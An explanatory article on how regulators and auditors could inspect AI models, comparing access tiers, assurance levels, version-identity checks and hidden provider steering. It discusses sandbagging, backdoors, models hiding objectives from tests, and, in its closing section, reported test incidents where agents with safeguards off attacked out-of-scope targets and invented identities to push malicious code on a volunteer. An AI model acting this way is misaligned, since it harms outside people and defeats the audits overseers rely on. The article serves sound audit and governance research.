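# Giving regulators a more inspectable version of a deployed AI model

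## What it means to inspect one version of a model and deploy another

The developer of an AI model can run one version for the public and give outside examiners another version, or deeper access, that shows more of how the model works. The deployed version is the model that answers real users, together with the software around it. The audit version is what the examiners receive. Most of the arrangement's difficulties arise because the examiners' findings are about the audit version, while the public uses the deployed one. No founding paper or statute sets out the idea. It draws on separate lines of research into how much access auditors need, how to make models understandable, how to test whether two programs behave alike, and how to prove which computation a machine has run.

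### A lender and its regulator

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) describes such a model as a mapping f: X → A from an applicant's financial history x to a decision f(x) to extend or deny credit.

The model computes that decision with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which the model uses to multiply and combine its inputs. Activations are the intermediate results for one applicant. Suppose one unit of the lender's network multiplies the applicant's debt ratio by 2.0 and the number of late payments by 0.4, then adds the results. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and three late payments produces an activation of 2.2, and one with a ratio of 0.2 and no late payments produces 0.4. The weights, 2.0 and 0.4, are the same for both applicants. Large networks have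 billions of weights, and few of their units correspond to anything so easy to name.

The decision an applicant receives comes from a larger system than the model's weights. The lender adds a cutoff score, perhaps a fraud filter, and a web form that turns the applicant's answers into numbers. The rest of the system matters even more for language models. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model a coding service actually runs, lists five things the provider controls: the weights, the sampling configuration (the rules for picking each next word), the reasoning mode, the system prompts and other context that the provider adds, and the numerical format of the arithmetic.

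An auditor here is an outsider who examines the model against stated criteria. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines audits as structured evaluations that look for risks and assess how well models and methods meet set requirements. A regulator is a public body with legal authority over the lender, and it may audit the model itself or rely on an auditor's work. The lender wants profit, while the regulator also cares about fairness and the stability of the financial system.

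Gillis and colleagues point out that a regulator that judges a lender only by outcomes may punish bad luck, because defaults depend partly on who happens to apply and on how the economy turns. They see an opportunity to inspect the lending rule after training and before deployment, when it is complete but hasn't harmed anyone. Regulators have no such opportunity with a human loan officer's discretion. In March, the hypothetical regulator studies an audit version that lets its staff trace how income, debt and late payments add up to a refusal. In April, the lender starts answering applicants with the deployed version. How much the March inspection tells the regulator about the April decisions depends on how the two versions are related.

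### Disclosure and understanding

Here, transparency means how much the developer discloses about a model, and interpretability means how much of the model people can understand once they see it. If the lender handed over every weight of a large network, it would be fully transparent, but the regulator's staff might still be unable to explain a single refusal. If the lender instead used a ten-line points table and kept it secret, the model would be interpretable, because anyone could follow the table, but not transparent.

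Many writers draw this distinction differently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism itself and contrasts it with after-the-fact explanations. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, combine both ideas and call a system transparent if its developers have made it visible and understandable.

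Lipton's paper also shows that "interpretable" can mean different things. On a strict reading, a model is interpretable if a person can use the inputs and weights to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. On a weaker reading, each part need only have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with blood pressure over 150". Size matters more than the type of model on the strict reading, and Lipton argues that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A developer's promise of an "interpretable version" therefore means little unless the developer specifies who should be able to understand what about the model.

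### Why a developer would want two versions

One reason is that a lender that uses only models people can read has less freedom to fit its predictions to the data, and may predict defaults less well. How much accuracy it loses is disputed. In a statement on a US senator's website, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes 2HELPS2B, a points score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients, and maintains that no black-box model built from the same data could be more accurate. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and cited interpretability as a motive. If Rudin is right about data of this kind, the invented lender may not need a second version. But her example covers a small number of clinical measurements, so it is weak evidence that a readable model could match a large language model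 at writing software.

Speed and storage costs are also reasons to deploy a less inspectable version. A model that writes out its reasoning before each answer takes longer than one that answers directly, and recording every activation for every applicant would take far more storage than recording only decisions. A developer may accept the delay and extra storage for an audit but not for serving the whole public.

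Companies also want to keep details of their models secret, and Smith and colleagues list competition, intellectual property and legal exposure, for instance over copyright, among their reasons. *Auditing AI* observes that an auditor with the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model could recreate the whole system. Sharing the weights alone is a serious exposure, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A lender that makes its scoring rule public also risks manipulation by borrowers. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same, which raises their score without improving their ability to repay. A regulator can study the rule without gaining this opportunity.

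Secrecy also makes AI rules harder to enforce. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a way to explain models from their past outputs alone, enforcement often falters because regulators have weak or no access rights and so lack evidence.

All this assumes that the regulator needs more than the public gets, which some researchers doubt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and argues that queries and answers are enough, with less risk to proprietary technology and private data. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough because there are far too many possible inputs to try, rare failures slip past ordinary test sets, and a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. For example, in an older medical case described in Lipton's paper, a model rated pneumonia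 patients with asthma as less likely to die because such patients in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, but using it to decide whom to treat first would have endangered those patients.

The disagreement narrows once the audit's question is fixed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, accepts behavioural tests as sufficient for bounding bias and for showing that a capability is present, but not for showing that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests leaves the same record as a model without one. An audit of the lender may need only queries to compare approval rates between two groups, but it must inspect the model's internals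 to provide assurance that no unusual combination of inputs triggers a different rule.

### Three forms of audit version

The simplest audit version is the same model with more of it exposed. The lender runs one set of weights, applicants see decisions, and the regulator also sees activations or the weights. Researchers call access black-box if it covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box if it adds some internal signals, and white-box if it includes all weights and activations. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its parameters.

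A developer can also switch the same model to a mode that is easier to read. The lender's model might answer applicants immediately, but write out its reasoning before deciding when the regulator inspects it. Both modes use the same weights, but the computation differs and may lead to a different decision, so it matters that *CertClaim* counts the reasoning mode as part of the service's configuration.

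The remaining form is a surrogate model, a separate and more interpretable model trained or written to imitate the deployed one. Its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs or internal steps match those of the original on stated inputs. The lender might keep its large network in service and give the regulator a short decision tree that reproduces most of its decisions. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested a recent variant in which language models were asked to read a small clinical prediction network, explain it and write a surrogate for it. Some models had the network's weights in their prompt and no tools, some had the weights and a calculator, and some had a calculator and the network's predictions but not its weights.

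### Version identity and functional equivalence

How far findings about an audit version apply to the deployed one depends partly on version identity, which means that the weights and settings under inspection are the ones running in production. Version identity can fail without any dishonesty, as when the lender retrains its model in April on new data, or keeps the weights but moves the cutoff score from 0.60 to 0.65. Providers can also break it deliberately. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) deals with providers that advertise one language model and serve another. Differences between models of one family can be subtle, and a provider can hide them with prompts or by editing the output. Outside auditors typically see only the same fixed interface as customers.

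A product name doesn't establish that the inspected model and the deployed model are the same. A commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a model without revealing it, lets an auditor detect a later swap. But *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proposal for proving that a given model produced a given answer, warns that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name. If the lender calls its model "LoanScore 4" and registers a commitment, someone else still has to check that the committed weights are the ones the name refers to.

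The deployed version of a model, f_D, and the audit version, f_A, are fully functionally equivalent if f_D(x) = f_A(x) for every possible input x, even if they differ internally. Hardly anyone can check this for a large model, so a practical claim is that f_D(x) and f_A(x) differ by no more than a specified tolerance ε for every x in a specified set of inputs S. Language models can answer the same question differently on each run, so for them the comparison has to be between the probabilities of the answers.

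Suppose the lender's two versions give scores between 0 and 1 that agree to within 0.01 on last year's 50,000 applications. With a cutoff of 0.60, an applicant who scores 0.604 on one and 0.598 on the other gets opposite decisions, even though the scores are within the tolerance. This result also doesn't establish that the versions agree on applicants unlike last year's. The versions can also make the same decisions for different reasons. One might refuse people for high debt and the other for living in postcodes where debt was high last year, with the same refusals on all 50,000 applications.

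If version identity holds for the weights and every setting, equivalence follows, apart from random sampling and small differences in rounding. Equivalence does not establish identity, because different weights can give the same answers. For an audit version that exposes the production weights, the developer has to show little more than identity. For a readable mode, the developer must show that the weights are identical and also provide evidence that switching modes does not change the decisions. A surrogate requires evidence of both identity and matching decisions, because the developer measures its fidelity against a copy of the network, and the result applies to real applicants only if that copy is the one in service.

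Regulators already let developers apply conclusions about one model to another on looser grounds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety rules, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, let a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The developer may then skip independent external evaluation for that risk. Two models can meet all three conditions and still answer many individual questions differently.

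### Whether any regulator receives such a version

On 4 December 2026, a short search of news, the web and research papers found no law requiring an interpretable version of a model built for a regulator, and no laboratory programme offering one. A search this short could have missed one.

The EU Code comes closest. It asks developers to give evaluation teams, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients (which measure how small changes would affect the output), raw output scores and written chains of reasoning, along with the version of the model that has the fewest safety mitigations. Examiners can use this second version to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, but it need not be easier to read than the public one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code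 does not specify what "appropriate" access means.

Elsewhere, the law mostly requires documents. The amended AI Act, as quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's "general logic" and gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to clear explanations. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven instruments, including the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and California's SB-53, and found that all seven accept behavioural evidence, in four cases together with documentation. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers a related practice in a checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. It tells organisations that run "challenger" models alongside more interpretable ones to justify doing so, but the checklist concerns their own use of the two models.

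Governments have had trouble getting access even to the ordinary versions of models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) notes that the US federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers.

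## How audit proposals grade access to a model

A developer that promises a regulator "access" to a model may mean a login to a test interface or a room where inspectors can study every weight. Researchers have proposed several scales that would make such a promise specific. Some grade what the auditor can see, while others grade how much confidence the audit deserves or how strictly the rules should treat a particular use of AI.

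To compare levels of access, suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model can write working code for breaking into computers. The model can, but it produces nothing useful when the auditor asks. The developer may have trained it to refuse, a filter may be blocking its answers, or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than it could.

### Queries and answers only

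An auditor with black-box access can run a standard set of hacking tasks, rephrase the requests that fail, and use software to search for wordings that succeed. Casper and colleagues add that the auditor can develop an attack on an openly available model and then try it on the closed one. A single success shows that the model can do a task, but repeated failures don't rule it out, since nobody can try every prompt.

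An auditor who can only query a model faces other obstacles besides the number of possible prompts. The auditor can't separate the model from its filters, so a skilled model behind a strong filter looks the same as an unskilled one, though a thief who stole the weights would get the skill without the filter. Results also depend on how the auditor words the questions, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often differ from the reasoning that produced the answers.

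Casper and colleagues also worry that audits limited to a model's outputs lead to superficial repairs. An auditor with such limited access can report a fault but can say little about its cause, and the developer's main remedy is to train the model on the failing examples. This can teach the model to refuse requests without removing the underlying capability. They cite experiments in which researchers removed almost all of a language model's safety measures by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small number of harmful examples.

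### Weights, activations and the developer's records

Auditors can use fine-tuning to check for skills a model hasn't shown. If a model that refused every hacking task solves them after training on a few examples, it probably had the skill already, since a few examples are too little to teach it. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as requiring white-box or "de facto" white-box access.

White-box access also speeds up the search for revealing prompts. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model towards the forbidden output, so the auditor relies less on trial and error. A grey-box auditor who sees only the probabilities of possible next words gets weaker guidance. With full access, the auditor can also alter the activations directly instead of the text, which researchers call a latent-space attack. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, because models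 represent concepts more abstractly in their activations than in text.

All these methods try to make the capability appear, whereas interpretability tools can supply some evidence that a capability or habit is absent. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for a difference, but one who can also see the model's activations, its internal states, can train a small classifier to guess from them which politics the user has mentioned. If no classifier can do so, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander in this way.

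The test is harder to apply to hacking. Much of the relevant knowledge is also used in ordinary programming, so finding it inside the model proves little, and a classifier that finds nothing may be a poor one. Casper and colleagues describe such tools as imperfect and still under development, and accept that prompts written with human help remain among the most effective attacks on language models. They argue for white-box methods because these find different failures, including those triggered by prompts that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think of typing.

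"Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor assessing the model's hacking ability could check whether the training data included collections of attack code and which hacking tasks the developer had already tested. The records can also show how the company responded to a worrying result, which studying the weights would not reveal. This access is independent of the other kinds, so an auditor may have a full set of documents but be able to test the model only through queries.

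### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turn these categories into a scale for tests of dangerous capabilities. They grade access to the model, information about it and time for testing, then combine the three into Access Levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. They interpret these levels as corresponding to the three standards the EU Code of Practice uses to judge whether access is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

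AL1 gives the auditor black-box access to more than the public product. The auditor can query checkpoints saved during training, a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model with its input and output filters switched off. The auditor also reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The developer supplies the system prompt, a list of the tools the model can use, the dual-use topics in the model's training data (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), details of the safety measures, and statements about the developer's own test results. Testing lasts at least 20 business days.

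Auditors can test whether refusals or filters caused a model to fail a hacking test by rerunning it on a helpful-only version with the filters off. If that version writes working attack code, refusals or filters were hiding the skill. If it still fails, its chain of thought may show whether it couldn't solve the task or chose not to. However, a model that deliberately fails without writing down its intention would still look incapable.

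AL2 also lets the auditor fine-tune the model on data of their choice, control how it selects words, and see both the filters' responses to each prompt and the log-probabilities, which show how probable each word was under the model. The developer also discloses its testing methods in detail, the sampling settings used in service, and the model's connections to tools and data. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the correct first step of an attack. An auditor who samples 20 answers has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing that step, but one who can see log-probabilities can find it with one query.

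AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, direct access to the filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective the auditor can write as a formula. The documents now include a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports with transcripts, and the design of the software that lets the model act as an agent. The auditor gets more than 20 business days for the audit. An auditor could use the activations to look for signs of sandbagging, but the evidence that such tests work comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model.

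One proposal suggests access level AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. A developer can mix levels. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period because they give steadier estimates from fewer samples, but one kind of access rarely replaces another. For example, even with the full training data, a black-box auditor would struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

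Charnock and colleagues based the scale's levels partly on public reports of the access companies had already given evaluators. "State of the art" therefore reflects past practice as well as what a good test needs. They expect to revise the levels as practice changes.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published the same month, proposes a second scheme, which grades how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, apply to a company as a whole. Deep access is necessary for the higher levels but not sufficient. An auditor who spent six weeks with every weight and document of one model would have roughly the access that AL3 offers, but might still know nothing about the company's other models.

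| Level | Duration | What the auditor receives | What can still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, raw output scores, some internal documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, removable safeguards, safety documents, sample logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
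| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods nobody has anticipated; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

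Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. This finding supports only a narrow conclusion, because the auditor has accepted most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the model's internals to investigate sandbagging and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. These checks could reveal that the company published only its favourable results, though the auditor still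 assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

At AAL-3, the audit extends to every model the company has, including any that only staff use, such as a version trained for hacking. The auditor could discover a large undeclared training run by comparing the company's use of computing power with the runs it has declared. AAL-4 covers the possibility that the company also falsifies those records. Auditors would test the hardware for tampering, destroying samples if necessary, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

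The model's behavior may conceal a capability from everyone, or the developer may know about the capability and hide it from the auditor. Charnock and colleagues' access levels mainly help the auditor with the first case, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 help most with the second. Genuine records and hardware would not reveal a skill that no existing test can bring out.

The labels also vary between schemes, even though Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers. Raw output scores belong to AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning in grey-box access, while Casper's earlier paper did not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, without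 any view inside the model.

Proposals also disagree about how much access regulators usually have. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list grey-box or white-box access as typical. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the outside regulator as their standard example of a black-box investigator, who arrives after the harm and depends on the provider's cooperation for any further access. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box" access therefore can't tell what the auditor had access to, which supports the demand by Casper and colleagues that auditors disclose exactly what access they had and which methods they used.

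### Receiving an answer instead of the model

An auditor with a narrow enough question may not need to hold the model. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes arrangements that enforce preset rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag contains a bomb without learning what else is in it. Similarly, an auditor could learn what share of hacking tasks a model solved, without the auditor seeing the model's weights or the developer seeing the tasks.

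The approach responds to problems with ordinary sharing. Someone who receives a copy of something can usually do anything with it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Sharing one useful fact also tends to reveal others, as when someone shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. Bringing in a trusted third party only creates another well-informed body that needs oversight.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts. In the hacking audit, input privacy hides the weights from the auditor and the test tasks from the developer during the calculation. Output privacy prevents the auditor from working out the weights from the result. Input verification shows that the weights came from the stated source, and output verification shows that the agreed calculation took place. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement later.

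A fixed question also limits what the auditor can learn. If the model solves 3% of the tasks when the auditor expected none, the auditor will want to see which ones it solved and how, but the agreed rules may not allow it. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, also needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

In *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023) also propose giving the regulator results instead of weights. A new office would oversee commercial AI through tiered explainability and benchmarking requirements, with standard measures for each high-risk use. A hiring system would need fairness statistics and input influence measures, which estimate how much each piece of information about an applicant affects the decision. A suitable measure for self-driving cars would be the distance covered without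 a crash in normal driving conditions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which collected public comments on AI accountability, quotes the researchers in *Calibrate accountability inputs to risk levels* comparing their approach to drug regulation, where different medicines carry different restrictions.

Under this proposal, developers would run automated audits to the office's specification and publish the scores in a register that lets people compare products. The hypothetical lender's entry might show a regulator how strongly an applicant's postcode affects the decision, without the regulator having to examine the network's internals. The register would be less useful for the hacking question, because a benchmark measures only how the model behaves on the test. Grabowicz and colleagues want test data that developers have never seen, which makes it harder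 to tune a model to the test, but a model could still underperform on unfamiliar questions.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

An auditor with more access could leak or misuse more. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct some of the weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to launch a cyberattack. Detailed accounts of the training data could help competitors copy the developer's methods, and an auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deep audits also take staff time and can delay a release.

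Most of these objections come from researchers who favour deeper access and argue that safeguards can answer them, so developers might put the case more forcefully, as Google did while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021. Casper and colleagues quote its claim that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated and also suspect less public motives, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance or create legal liability.

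The main technical way to avoid giving auditors a copy of the model is a restricted interface. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers and receives the results, while the weights stay on the servers. This protects the weights only if the auditor can't work them out from the results. In the lender's network, an auditor who learned that a debt ratio of 0.5 contributed 1.0 to a unit could divide 1.0 by 0.5 to get the weight of 2.0. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also describe an arrangement in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and submit the finished tests to run on the real one.

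Some audit work is easier in person, in a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can examine the weights more freely than through an interface but would find it hard to take anything away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues mention monitored devices and the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of business decisions it could influence.

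Contracts and professional penalties help deter leaks, but they can't recover weights that someone has already leaked. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because developers regularly recruit from one another. This is a fair reply to concerns about leaked know-how, but each additional person with access still adds some risk that the weights will be stolen.

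Secure enclaves, areas of a chip that hide a calculation even from the machine's operator, could protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this purpose, but only on small systems outside production. They also want the test environment to prevent the developer from seeing the questions, since the company could otherwise prepare the model for them.

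The objection about cost has fewer answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person at each company, which would shorten negotiations but leave most of the audit's cost unchanged. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

### Matching the audited version to the deployed one

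Deep access to a model would do little to protect the public if a different version were in service. None of the access categories that Casper and colleagues define requires the examined model to be the deployed one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the 20 business days before release that evaluators will have tested something too different from the final product, but none of their three access levels requires the developer to prove that the two match. Auditors receive the system prompt at AL1 and the sampling settings at AL2, which would help them notice a difference if the developer reports both accurately.

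On Brundage and colleagues' scale, every audit level above AAL-1 includes a check that the audited models match the deployed ones. At AAL-2, the auditor develops statistical signatures of the models' behaviour and uses them to confirm the match. AAL-3 adds automated monitoring for later changes, and a certificate stops being valid when a material change occurs. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation.

An audit can miss risks in two ways. In configuration drift, a company keeps the same weights but adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit. In portfolio blindness, the audit examines the flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. Checking the flagship's identity would help with configuration drift but not with portfolio blindness.

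Even under a rule that the versions must match, auditors can examine more than the deployed one. The helpful-only model in AL1 differs from the public model by design, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards because these show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. If the helpful-only version writes working attack code, the auditor has found that skill in a model closely related to the deployed one. To draw conclusions about the deployed model, the auditor must also know how the developer made one from the other and confirm that the public is getting the version the developer describes.

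The other proposals leave more to whoever applies them. Trask and colleagues' input verification could include proof that the weights came from the production servers, but only if the audit's designers ask for it. An entry in Grabowicz and colleagues' register would go out of date if the developer retrained the system without repeating the audit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving the model's version as an unsolved problem for a regulator with only black-box access. A provider can update a model without telling anyone, and an investigator who saved a harmful answer may then be unable to reproduce it.

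## The same weights with more of the system exposed

The simplest audit version keeps the deployed model's weights and might let the auditor see the probabilities from which the system picks each word, the activations inside the network, or the answers before a filter removes some of them. It is cheap to produce because the developer doesn't have to train anything new. But the other parts of the deployed system can change the answers.

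### The parts of a deployed system

A language model reads text and gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A deployed system adds several steps around that calculation:

- Routing: software decides which of several models will answer, perhaps a small one for easy questions. This choice fixes the weights, θ.
- System prompt, s: the model reads the developer's instructions, and any documents the system has retrieved, along with the user's question x.
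- Numerical precision, p: many providers store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the rounding shifts the logits slightly.
- Steering, b: software raises some logits and lowers others, with strength λ, or alters the activations during the calculation.
- Sampling settings, T: the system either always takes the most probable word or draws one at random, with more or less freedom.
- Output filter, g: a separate program passes the finished answer, blocks it or replaces it.

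With steering applied to the logits z, the whole system is f_D(x) = g(sample_T(z_θ,p(s, x) + λb)), and it computes the steered logits and samples from them again for every word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes deployed systems as a similar composite and argues that auditing a model is different from auditing the system that serves it.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot which of three accounting packages to buy. The weights give package A a probability of 0.50, B 0.30 and C 0.20. The system always picks the most probable word, so when an auditor runs the weights without the provider's steering software, it recommends A. In production, that software adds 1.1 to B's logit, which triples B's odds against each rival. The probabilities become 0.31 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.13 for C, so the public system recommends B. The auditor could not detect this change by studying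 the weights, because it comes from the software around the model.

The same thing can happen without steering. A line in the system prompt could make B more likely, or rounding could decide between two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the answer would then build on the chosen word. An auditor who asks for output probabilities therefore needs to know where in the process the developer records them, because the weights alone can give B a probability of 0.30 while the deployed service gives it a different one.

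A deployed system may also apply different rules to different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a refusal boundary that OpenAI can make stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also applies tighter rules to users it believes are under 18. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same weights and get different answers, and an auditor's test account shows only how the system treats similar accounts.

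### Steering that the provider doesn't disclose

Camargo is mainly concerned with steering that neither users nor auditors know about. He calls hidden commercial influence on a general-purpose assistant "Probability Placement", as in the accounting packages example. Unlike a ban on naming rivals, a shift in probabilities leaves every answer possible, so no single answer reveals it. A provider could also steer answers on political topics, or steer some users more strongly than others.

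Auditors who see only the outputs can't tell steering from training. Camargo proves this for any fixed question. Let P be the probabilities that the weights produce and Q the probabilities that the provider wants, where Q gives zero probability to any word that P does. Adding log(Q/P) to each word's logit turns P into Q exactly, but a different model could produce Q without steering. In the example, a second company could train a model that recommends B 56% of the time, and auditors couldn't tell from any number of answers which company had steered its model and which had trained the preference in.

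The proof doesn't show that steering is easy. It allows a separate adjustment for every question, and matching another model on all of them could require running that model. A provider that just wants to sell accounting software needs only a much cruder adjustment, which an auditor has a better chance of finding.

Access to the weights lets the auditor compare them with the public service. If both systems draw words at random, 100 questions about accounting software would produce about 30 recommendations of B from the unsteered weights and about 56 from the public service, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the auditor would have to think of asking about accounting software, and couldn't tell from the gap whether the provider had used a different checkpoint, a system prompt, retrieved documents or steering. Camargo therefore wants providers to attest to their run-time settings as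 well as their weights.

He presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial ends, but shifting word probabilities is a well-established technique. Large services already do this with watermarking systems such as SynthID-Text, so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Outside evaluators more often remove safeguards than add tools for inspecting the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has arrangements with developers to switch off their cyber classifiers, which detect and block help with hacking. Its 2026 tests show that the tested system can differ from the public one in other ways too.

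In July, AISI ran hacking challenges on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations over the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

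AISI stressed that these conditions did not reflect public access to the models. It had switched off the classifiers and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The incident shows that these models can behave this way, but not which change mattered most or how often the public versions would do the same. AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

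AISI then built a simulation around this kind of attack and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before release, again with the classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment was fake. It added that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

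The system card reports a lower figure from AISI's testing, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed. The two figures may count different sets of runs or different stages of an attack, so they may not be directly comparable. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 samples. That change cut the rate about thirtyfold, so the rate depends on the wording of the task as well as the weights.

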